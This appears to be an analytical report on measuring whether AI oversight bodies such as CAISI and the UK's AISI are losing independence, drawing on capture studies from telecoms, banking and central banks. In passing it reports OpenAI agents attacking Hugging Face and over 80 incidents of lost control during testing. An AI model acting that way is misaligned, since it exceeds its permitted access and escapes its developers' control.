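De Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, studied how state commissions set the rent that new telephone companies paid to use established companies' copper lines. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let the new companies rent these lines, which connected customers to the established companies' networks. New companies wanted the rent low, and established companies wanted it high.

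The law required these prices to reflect costs, but they varied more than costs could easily explain. At the end of 2002, a line cost $7.70 a month in Manhattan and $12.14 in Houston. In the 2005 working paper, de Figueiredo and Edwards compared prices with more than 53,000 donations, worth over $22 million, to candidates for state legislatures. The commissions did not receive this money, but legislators control the commissions' budgets and powers.

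Entrants gained when they gave a larger share of the donations. An increase of 10 percentage points in their share was associated with prices about 4% lower, while a larger share from established companies was associated with higher prices. A count of total donations would have missed this effect, because the money did not benefit the telecoms industry as a whole. Lower prices helped businesses in city centres but put pressure on the profits that established companies used to keep residential and rural bills down.

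The evidence for causation is reasonable but not conclusive. A simple comparison across all states and years showed no relationship, and one appeared only when the researchers followed each state over time, which removed permanent differences such as geography. They calculated that unmeasured factors would have to be more than five times as strongly related to donations as the measured ones to explain the whole result. They also tried to rule out that companies gave more where they already expected to win, but their method ranked states by the same donations, so it offers limited protection.

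Research on other kinds of policy is less alarming. The Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo* summarises a study which found that, on average, companies do not benefit when a candidate they funded wins. That study covered many companies and policies, and telecoms prices may be unusual because one commission's decision moved money directly from one group of donors to another. *The Market for Legislative Influence over Regulatory Policy* adds that telecoms companies responded to their rivals' donations, as they might if they believed donations could buy influence.

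AI developers also disagree about regulation, so a monitor should compare what rival companies give to the legislators who control an oversight body. The body's later decisions might favour the developers that gave the most, even if the industry as a whole gained nothing.

### How much warning these patterns give

The gap between bank supervisors is a lagging sign of lost independence, because examiners have already made lenient decisions by the time anyone can compare them, and each new comparison takes at least a year. With the reservation about problem banks, it is still a leading sign of the damage, because it can appear before a bank gets into serious trouble.

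Commissioners' terms are the earliest of these signs because they are public before the commissioners take office. But they indicate a standing risk and do not show that a particular commissioner will be timid. The missing reviews appear later, and only someone who knows that costs have fallen can notice them. Leaver linked the missing reviews to higher bills but not to any later failure.

Political donations give a few months' warning at best. De Figueiredo and Edwards found that prices followed the balance of donations in the same two-year electoral cycle, while donations in the previous cycle had no clear additional effect. A monitor would need to see the donations before the commission announced its decision, but many disclosure rules are too slow for that.

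### California's first year

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to check their claims.

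In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but California officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mainly covers loss of control that causes death or injury. A count of reports under it would therefore have missed one of the year's most serious incidents because of the statute's narrow definition, not because officials were lenient. The following month, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

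A second case is easier to check. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group complained that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general could respond by bringing a case or publicly explaining why there was no violation. Prolonged silence would be more worrying, although it could also mean that a confidential investigation is under way.

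### Lawsuits from attorneys general

The attorney general has acted against OpenAI under much older laws. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

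OpenAI has replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. One way to test this complaint is to compare how the state treats similar incidents at other developers. If the treatment differs, the state should be able to point to differences in the harm or in the companies' precautions or honesty.

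Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

These cases show that general enforcers can act without waiting for a specialist AI body. We can infer little from them about the independence of the specialist bodies, which have different powers. The attorneys general in both states are elected, so suing an AI company may win them votes. That incentive gives them some protection from the timidity Leaver described, but it could also encourage them to bring weak cases against unpopular companies.

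### The EU and New York

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The August start leaves very little time in 2026 to investigate a developer, hear its defence and reach a decision, so the number of fines that year is weak evidence of whether the AI Office is lenient. The earlier steps would be more informative, especially how often the office requests documents, how long companies take to answer and whether it evaluates a model itself.

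New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates a specialist oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and outsiders will be able to follow that office's record.

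AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with a similar one in Illinois. Because the laws overlap, officials in different states may receive reports about the same incident. If New York officials repeatedly ask about incidents that California officials don't pursue, this would resemble the comparison between bank supervisors, but it would be rougher because the states define incidents differently and officials in one state may wait for another to act.

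### What outsiders can measure now

The time from an incident report to official action is easy to calculate if both dates are public. California filed its lawsuit about four months after the Hugging Face attack and less than seven weeks after serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, which seems quick for such a complicated case. But average response times can mislead if they include only finished cases. An agency that settled two easy cases in a month and ignored eight others would appear very fast. A better measure is the share of all incidents that still had no response after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

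The share of reports that an agency follows up would show whether it ignores bad news. Following up could mean asking for more information, inspecting the company or giving a reason for taking no action. With few reports, the share will be very uncertain. If an agency followed up three of five, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate would run from about 15% to 95%. To calculate the share, outsiders need to know both how many reports the agency received and how many it followed up. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries that combine and anonymize the incident reports it receives. Unless it adds follow-up figures, outsiders will not be able to calculate the share.

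Severity is the penalty divided by the maximum the law allows, so a $100,000 fine under a $1 million limit would score 10%. The maximum can depend on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the maximum would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every customer OpenAI misled, the maximum could be far higher. The state also wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, which could matter much more than the fine. Severity is therefore most useful for comparing similar cases under the same law.

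Disagreement between two bodies testing the same model is probably the most promising measure, because a monitor can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Suppose AISI and METR each rated the danger of four models from 1 to 5. A monitor should calculate both the average difference between their ratings and the average size of the gap, ignoring which body was higher. If AISI was one point lower on two models and one point higher on the other two, the average difference would be zero and the average gap would be one, which would suggest an imprecise test. If AISI was one point lower on all four, both figures would be one in size, and leniency would be a possible explanation.

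This would need fewer cases than the banking study. If two bodies were equally strict and their disagreements were independent of each other, the chance that the same body would be more lenient in all six of six disagreements is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. Real disagreements would be less independent, because successive models resemble each other and each body tends to reuse its methods. One body might also have had better access or more time. A gap that widened while methods and access stayed the same would be stronger evidence of growing leniency than a constant gap.

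The two bodies would have to test the same version of the model and record their conclusions before seeing each other's. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Joint work saves time and lets testers share expertise, but it does not produce two independent judgments. Agarwal and colleagues left out examinations that state and federal supervisors carried out at the same time. The institutes could keep most of the benefits of cooperation by rating a few models separately each year and publishing both results.

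## Do dismissals, budget cuts and halted reports signal political control?

A new director of CAISI, the American AI testing centre, left within days in April 2026. In June, US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop releasing its reviews of AI models, and the next director left in July. These events look like political control, but governments also replace officials and reorganise agencies for ordinary reasons, so it helps to know how reliably such signs have indicated political control elsewhere.

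### What a law cannot guarantee

Even when a law gives the head of an agency a fixed term and forbids ministers to give orders, a minister can privately ask the head to resign, and the head can agree. Officials who fear for their jobs may also do what politicians want before anyone asks. On the other hand, a body with no legal protection can be fairly independent if politicians value its reputation.

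*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared the legal independence of Western European regulators with how freely they acted, and concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

Officials' actual tenure can be shorter than their legal term, as it was at Argentina's central bank. The law gave the governor four years, but governors customarily offered to resign whenever the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister did. Between 1950 and 1989, the average governor lasted about 13 months.

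### Counting changes of governor

The Argentine example comes from *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), in which Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared central banks in up to 72 countries. They scored each bank's legal independence from 0 to 1, using 16 features of its charter such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. They measured independence in practice by the turnover rate, which is the number of changes of governor divided by the number of years. Eight changes in 40 years would give a rate of 0.2, or an average term of five years.

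"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" treated a turnover rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 central bank governors a year as a warning. The rates ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina. A governor who lasts less than four or five years will often leave before the government does, and may find it hard to resist politicians or to plan beyond the next election.

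The researchers then compared both measures with inflation, which independent central banks are supposed to restrain. They measured inflation as π/(1 + π), where π is the yearly rate, so that a few countries with runaway prices would not dominate the results. Inflation of 100% scores 0.5 on this scale, and inflation of 1,000% scores about 0.91. Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal index did not predict inflation, but countries that changed governors more often had higher inflation.

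Part of this link may exist because governments dismiss central bank governors who fail to control prices. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) followed governors in 137 countries and found that high inflation made early replacement more likely.

High turnover is some evidence of dependence, but low turnover is even harder to interpret, as Cukierman and colleagues acknowledged. A governor may stay for 20 years by never refusing the finance minister anything, so a long tenure is hardly any evidence of independence. The same difficulty arose with auditors whom no client ever drops.

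Cukierman and Webb (1995) later refined the measure by counting how often a governor left within six months of a political change, such as a new government. This excludes many ordinary retirements and focuses on the departures that politicians most likely caused.

Appointments also seem to matter more than budgets. *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) tracked the output of seven US federal agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations and found that all seven responded to political pressure. New appointments were the most important tool, ahead of budget changes, legislation and reorganisation. On this evidence, a monitor with little time should watch who runs an agency before watching its budget.

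### When the government owns a competitor

Legal independence did make a difference in telecoms. When European countries opened their telephone markets, new companies had to pay the old national operator to connect calls to its customers. The regulator set or approved this price, but many governments still owned shares in the old operator and gained when the price was high.

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied these prices in the 15 countries then in the EU, from 1997 to 2003. They built an index of each regulator's independence from features of its design, such as its funding and its division of powers with the ministry. Prices were higher where the government owned more of the operator, which suggests that governments pressured regulators to protect the state's investment. The effect was weaker where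 the regulator scored higher on this index.

The study does not prove that those features reduced the interference, because governments willing to create an independent regulator may have been less inclined to interfere anyway. But the result fits the pattern in central banking, where the law was informative in industrial countries. Legal guarantees are probably most informative where governments usually obey them and where the guarantees cover money and powers as well as a fixed term.

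What a government stands to gain also matters. A ministry with no stake in an operator had less reason to interfere with its prices, even if the regulator was weak. If a government buys shares in an AI developer, monitors should look much more closely at how the government's testing institute treats that developer.

### The US centre changes its name and mission

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the Commerce Department. The institute had no statute of its own, so the next administration could change its name, mission and head without asking Congress.

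In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, judged that the centre's main role was more or less unchanged. It would still test models and look for vulnerabilities, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact within the government.

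By October 2026, the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the centre's national security testing to unclassified work on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also directs the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

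That last task is the most relevant to independence, because staff who represent American companies' interests abroad will find it awkward to publish evidence that those companies' products are dangerous. Still, the government changed the mission openly, and the change does not show that anyone has interfered with a test.

### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked a different director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

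Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic. *The Washington Post* had reported much the same, citing anonymous sources. The public record establishes that Commerce chose Burns and then replaced Burns with Fall, but the claims about the White House's role and motive rest on unnamed sources.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce confirmed the resignation and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the centre. A Commerce official said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. An observer could compare this account with Commerce's April announcement. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the post still had no permanent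 director in early November.

By the central bank measure, the centre's turnover rate is about 1.0 heads a year, slightly worse than Argentina's. The centre was about 3.1 years old in December 2026 and had lost three heads by then, counting Burns and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left soon after Trump took office. Leaving out Burns, who barely started, reduces the rate to 0.65.

AISI, the British institute, has had at least two changes of director over the same period, so its rate is also about 0.65. Nobody has reported that ministers forced those directors out. Even one change of head would give any institute of this age a rate of about 0.3, which is above the warning level. Cukierman and colleagues could average over decades, but a three-year record is too short for the rate to mean much.

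The circumstances of each departure are more informative. Burns left too soon to be judged on results, so poor performance can't have been the reason. Dismissing someone over a former employer would be political, though some people might see it as a precaution against a conflict of interest. That concern is reasonable, since SEC reviewers have missed errors in their old firms' audits. But a government worried only about that conflict could have made Burns step aside from testing Anthropic's models, as Paul Christiano did at CAISI for OpenAI's.

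The length of a vacancy also matters. A government can remove an acting head at any time without announcing a dismissal, and Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. A monitor could record the share of each year that a body spends without a permanent head, and check whether the government appointed one by the date it promised.

### What the centre stopped publishing

The order to stop publishing came after a 2 June 2026 executive order on AI security. According to Budd (2026), a Republican senator's letter to two White House officials, the executive order directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

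A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Security is a plausible reason for the pause, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, and the government might need time to decide what it could safely release. But a government that would rather avoid bad news about American companies could also use security as a pretext.

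The officials reportedly called the halt a pause, so an observer can check whether it ends. Five months later, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

This description of a halt is too broad. NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. Six days later it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model conducted jointly with the British institute. NIST also lists a later item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and draft guidance on evaluation methods. A monitor who only counted the centre's publications would not have detected a halt.

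Every model that NIST lists as the subject of an evaluation since the 2025 renaming is Chinese, while the joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024. The Kimi K3 assessment includes results for American models, but only as averages. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The assessment does not identify those American models, so readers can't tell which developer's model is the most dangerous.

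Most of the centre's work was private even before June. ExecutiveGov reported in May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but NIST lists only a few. The June order may therefore have changed less than the headlines suggest. A better measure would be the share of completed evaluations that the centre publishes, separately for American and foreign developers. If it published 5 of 10 evaluations of Chinese models and none of 30 evaluations of American ones, the gap would be hard to explain by the need to keep hacking methods secret, because that need applies to both.

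The centre's testing agreements also became less visible. It had renegotiated them to fit directives from Lutnick and the White House, according to ExecutiveGov. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website that described agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation. Outsiders can verify the deletion by comparing archived copies of the page, so it is better evidence than most of this story, although the department may have had an innocent reason for it.

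### Questions from Congress

Budd's letter is dated 26 June, so Congress began asking questions before August, the date ABC News gives. The senator praised the National Security Agency's expertise and asked the White House to let the centre's research appear "to the extent possible". His request is more telling than one from the opposition would be, because he belongs to the president's party and had less to gain from embarrassing the administration.

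Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the departures of both directors, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. It also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study both and publish as appropriate.

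The complaint about censorship findings is useful because those findings don't involve hacking or any American company. If the centre did drop them, neither security concerns nor a wish to protect American developers would explain the decision very well. On the other points, Khanna relied on the same press reports as everyone else, so the letter adds no independent evidence that the White House gave the orders, though a detailed reply from Commerce would.

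### A small budget that nobody cut

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years, the first of which began under Biden. Transformer puts the centre's real resources for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

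The administration did not obviously use the budget to punish the centre, since money was already scarce under a different US president, when the centre had another name. Scarce funding alone is not evidence of a change in political control, but it does weaken the centre by making staff more likely to leave for AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

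Congress may raise the amount. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

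When an agency's budget falls, the size of the cut matters less than who asked for it and whether similar agencies lost as much. If a testing centre loses 30% while the rest of its department loses 28%, the cause is probably austerity. Political punishment is a much better explanation if the centre loses 30% just after a critical report and the rest of the department loses nothing.

### Moving closer to the White House

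In October 2026, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the account, which came from an unnamed White House official. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be about when Burns lost the job.

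ABC News reported in November that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. ABC's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. This arrangement may be the planned transfer or a looser version of it. No official document describes either one, and the White House did not answer ABC's specific questions about the centre.

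The two reports partly support each other because their sources had different interests. The former officials may have wanted to raise an alarm, but the White House official was defending the move. An admission from someone who approves of an arrangement is usually better evidence that it exists than an accusation from a critic.

The official argued in defence that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. Events in June support this argument. The administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which several presidential advisers fought over. Testers who keep their distance from politics may be free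 to reach their own conclusions but still have them ignored.

ABC News adds that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios, one of its new managers, had told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources. But in November it was still receiving $10 million, and there is no evidence yet that the move has helped.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has publicly shown that it has changed a finding. The informal arrangement is a problem in itself, though, because it leaves no record of who may read a draft report, ask for changes or delay it. A published order that put the centre under Kratsios but left its conclusions to its technical staff would bring it just as close to the White House and be far less worrying.

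The best-documented facts are therefore the least alarming ones, such as the renamings, the flat budget, Fall's resignation and the acting director. The claims that would amount to political control are that the White House forced Burns out, ordered the halt and took over the management of staff, and these all depend on anonymous sources. Their accounts are broadly consistent and come from several news organisations, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss them. Monitors who accepted only official documents would have missed most of this case, but they would often be wrong if they accepted every anonymous report.

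### The British institute has no more protection in law

AISI is also part of a government ministry. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). No statute protects it, so ministers could reorganise it as easily as Lutnick reorganised CAISI.

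Britain's AISI has much more money than the American centre and more than three times as many staff. ABC News says the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times the funding, counting the American loan. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

AISI's leaders have been close to politicians as well. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would leave both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, and become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. An earlier interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence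 agency. Transformer treats these links as a source of AISI's influence across government.

Critics see similar closeness in Washington as a threat to independence. A link between testers and a head of government seems to be a useful warning sign only when it comes with something else, such as a halt in publication. AISI has kept publishing, including its Frontier AI Trends Report. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their mid-2026 models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

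This comparison shows that two bodies with equally weak legal protection can end up in different positions, but not that AISI would resist pressure from ministers. Most of the leading developers AISI tests are American, so an unflattering report usually does little harm to the British government. A damaging finding about a company the government was courting for a large investment would be a harder test of AISI's independence. AISI also needs developers' consent to access their models, so ministers who want good relations with those companies have a reason to avoid confrontation.

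People in Britain have begun to question whether AISI's role still makes sense. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. An institute that advises ministers, works with developers by agreement and might one day help to regulate them could have trouble doing all three. But disagreement about its purpose is not a sign that it is losing its independence.

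### The president's power to dismiss

Many proposals would protect American testers by making their agency independent. Congress has often tried to make agencies independent by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

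The Court has since greatly narrowed this protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal without cause. It left a narrow exception for lower-ranking officials with limited duties. The head of a small testing centre who cannot give companies orders might fit that exception, but the sole director of a powerful AI regulator would not.

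Members of multi-member commissions are not safe either. During 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two employment boards and the Federal Trade Commission while their lawsuits continued, although statutes protected all of them. That December, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the administration asked the Court to abandon the 1935 precedent that upheld such protections. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but an AI commission could hardly claim the same history. Even agencies that kept formal independence lost some freedom in February 2025, when an executive order required them to submit significant rules for White House review.

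In the United States, a clause protecting an agency's head from dismissal is now very weak evidence that the agency will be independent. Dismissals may also become a weaker sign of trouble if every new president routinely replaces the heads of all agencies, because a dismissal at an AI body would then reflect only the change of president. A removal in the middle of a presidential term, or just after an unwelcome finding, would still stand out.

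Congress could also protect the testing by requiring the centre to publish its results within a set time, send unedited copies to congressional committees, and record who asked for any changes. These duties would apply whoever ran the centre. The president could still dismiss a director for obeying them, but the public would know what the director had refused to hide. Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would at least make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The House bill would do more than that only if it included such duties.

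### Does political control help the industry?

Politicians who take over an oversight body sometimes do what the industry it oversees wants. In European telecoms, political influence kept prices high for the old national operators, because governments owned shares in them. American developers benefit from the US centre's task of resisting foreign regulation and from silence about their models' faults. In September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies to engage in "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

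In other cases the companies suffer. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) reports that in June the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model, citing security concerns. Hostility to Anthropic was also the reported reason for removing Burns. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, which we would not expect from a company that had captured the centre or was content to see it weaken.

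White House officials disagreed about what to do. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, who pushed to override state AI laws, as many developers would like. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen talks with Anthropic. A body controlled by such a group could be lenient one month and harsh the next, depending on who had the president's attention.

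Political control needs a different test from industry capture. Industry capture should shift decisions in the companies' favour, whereas political control may lead to different treatment for companies that please the government and those that have quarrelled with it. A monitor could record how long the government delayed each developer's models, how much it published about them and what reasons it gave, then compare cases with similar technical findings. In 2026, the administration disabled a model from Anthropic and delayed but then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This might reflect a real difference in danger, but outsiders cannot tell because the centre's evaluations of American models are not public.

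## How could the signs be combined into an early warning, and how often would it be wrong?

A director's early departure, a halt in publication and a tester's move to a developer can each have an innocent explanation. Several such signs together make a loss of independence more likely, but often by less than one would expect. Calculating how much more likely requires figures that nobody has yet collected for AI oversight bodies.

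### The signs side by side

| What to count | Where the data would come from | Leading or lagging | Direction of the evidence | Main innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who join a company soon after making decisions about it | Register of cases handled and next jobs | Lagging | Usually lenient towards that employer, often not overall | Companies hire capable people |
| New staff who assess a former employer | CVs and case assignments | Leading | Fewer errors found at the SEC; no overall effect among its lawyers | Few other people have the skills |
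| A company gains the power to choose or pay its auditor | Contracts and accounts | Leading | Strong evidence of leniency in Gujarat; weaker for bond ratings | No public or pooled money exists |
| Access or contracts that shrink after a critical report | Days of access, renewal dates | Leading | Plausible but untested | Costs or security |
| New conditions on industry fees, such as shorter deadlines | Funding agreements | Leading | Disputed at the FDA | Users also want faster decisions |
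| Members who advise only the company under review | Declarations of interest | Leading | Predicts favourable votes; cause unproven | The company invited people who already liked its work |
| A rise in industry's share of drafting roles | Committee lists | Leading | Members' backgrounds predict the kind of standard | Only companies will pay for experts' time |
| A gap in success between requests to weaken a rule and requests to strengthen it | Drafts and comments | Leading, until the rule is final | Weakening requests did better at the EPA | Better evidence or smaller requests |
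| One body rates the same companies more gently than another does | Parallel assessments | Lagging, but before the harm | Good at finding leniency, poor at explaining it | Different methods or access |
| Fewer investigations that the body opens itself | Case logs | Lagging | Linked to short terms in US electricity regulation | Fewer violations or fewer staff |
| A shift in rival companies' donations to the legislators in charge | Campaign finance records | Barely leading | Telecoms prices followed donations; other policies are mixed | Companies back likely winners |
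| Heads who leave early, especially after an unwelcome finding | Official announcements | Leading | High turnover went with inflation, but inflation also cost governors their jobs | Poor performance or a new government |
| A budget cut much larger than similar agencies suffer | Public accounts | Leading | Weaker than appointments as a means of control | Austerity |
| A fall in the share of completed tests that the body publishes | Publication lists and test totals | Lagging | No systematic study | Security |

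The best supported of the leading signs is that a company chooses its own auditor. This sign would not help much in identifying which AI evaluators are losing independence, because nearly every private evaluator works by agreement with the developer.

### How many alarms would be right?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 oversight bodies, and 10 of them will lose their independence over the next few years. A warning sign appears in 70% of those 10 and in 30% of the other 90, so it flags seven bodies that will lose their independence and 27 that won't. Only seven of the 34 alarms, or 21%, are correct.

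In general, the share of alarms that are right is bs / [bs + (1 − b)f], where b is the base rate (the share of all bodies that lose independence), s is the share of those bodies that show the sign, and f is the share of the remaining bodies that show it. The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 30 of the 100 bodies were going to lose their independence, half of the alarms from the same sign would be right. If only two were, fewer than 5% would be.

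If the monitor waited for two equally good signs that are independent of each other, both would appear in 49% of the bodies in trouble and 9% of the healthy ones, so 38% of its alarms would be right. With three such signs, the figure rises to 59%, but only about three of the 10 bodies in trouble would show all three, so the monitor would miss most of them.

A better rule might be to act when any two of three signs appear. This rule would catch about eight of the 10 bodies in trouble and raise about 19 false alarms, so 29% of alarms would be right. It would catch slightly more real cases than relying on one sign, and raise fewer false alarms.

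This assumes that the signs are independent, but real signs often have a common cause. A single plan to bring CAISSI under closer control could explain its lost directors, deleted web page and reported halt in publication, but so could an ordinary reorganisation. Suppose that among bodies already showing one sign, a related sign appears in 90% of those in trouble and 80% of the healthy ones. Requiring both signs for an alarm then raises the share of correct alarms from 21% to only 23%. A monitor should therefore count several signs as one if a single decision could have produced them all.

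Nobody knows the base rate for AI oversight bodies, and the closest figures are for central banks. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) used regular country reports on 118 central banks and found that about 10% faced political pressure in an average year from 2010 to 2018. An earlier summary by Binder, which included part of 2019, found that 39% had faced pressure at least once since 2010. A more recent survey, described in Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy*, found that around 15% had faced pressure or had other concerns about their independence.

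These rates are too high to serve as b, because some banks resisted the pressure. Binder recorded separately whether each bank reportedly resisted or gave in, and a monitor of AI bodies should do the same. Otherwise a director's public refusal of a minister's request would count as evidence that the institute had lost its independence.

### What chance alone would produce

Small numbers also cause false alarms. Suppose a fifth of the people who leave AI oversight bodies normally join AI companies. If 20 people leave an institute in a year, about four would be expected to join one, but eight or more would do so by chance about 3% of the time.

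False alarms become more common when a monitor watches several measures. If ten independent measures each have about a 3% chance of a false alarm in a given year, at least one will go off in about 28% of years. With five institutes and ten measures each, the figure is about 80%. Someone who noticed only the measure that had gone off, and forgot the other 49, would overestimate how unusual the alarm was.

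A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. Ten or more of 20 leavers would join AI companies by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But if the true share had doubled to 40%, the institute would reach ten only about a quarter of the time, compared with 58% for a threshold of eight. Adding up three years of departures works better. With 60 leavers and a threshold of 21, false alarms are still below 1%, and the monitor would notice a doubling about 80% of the time, though the doubling might have begun three years earlier.

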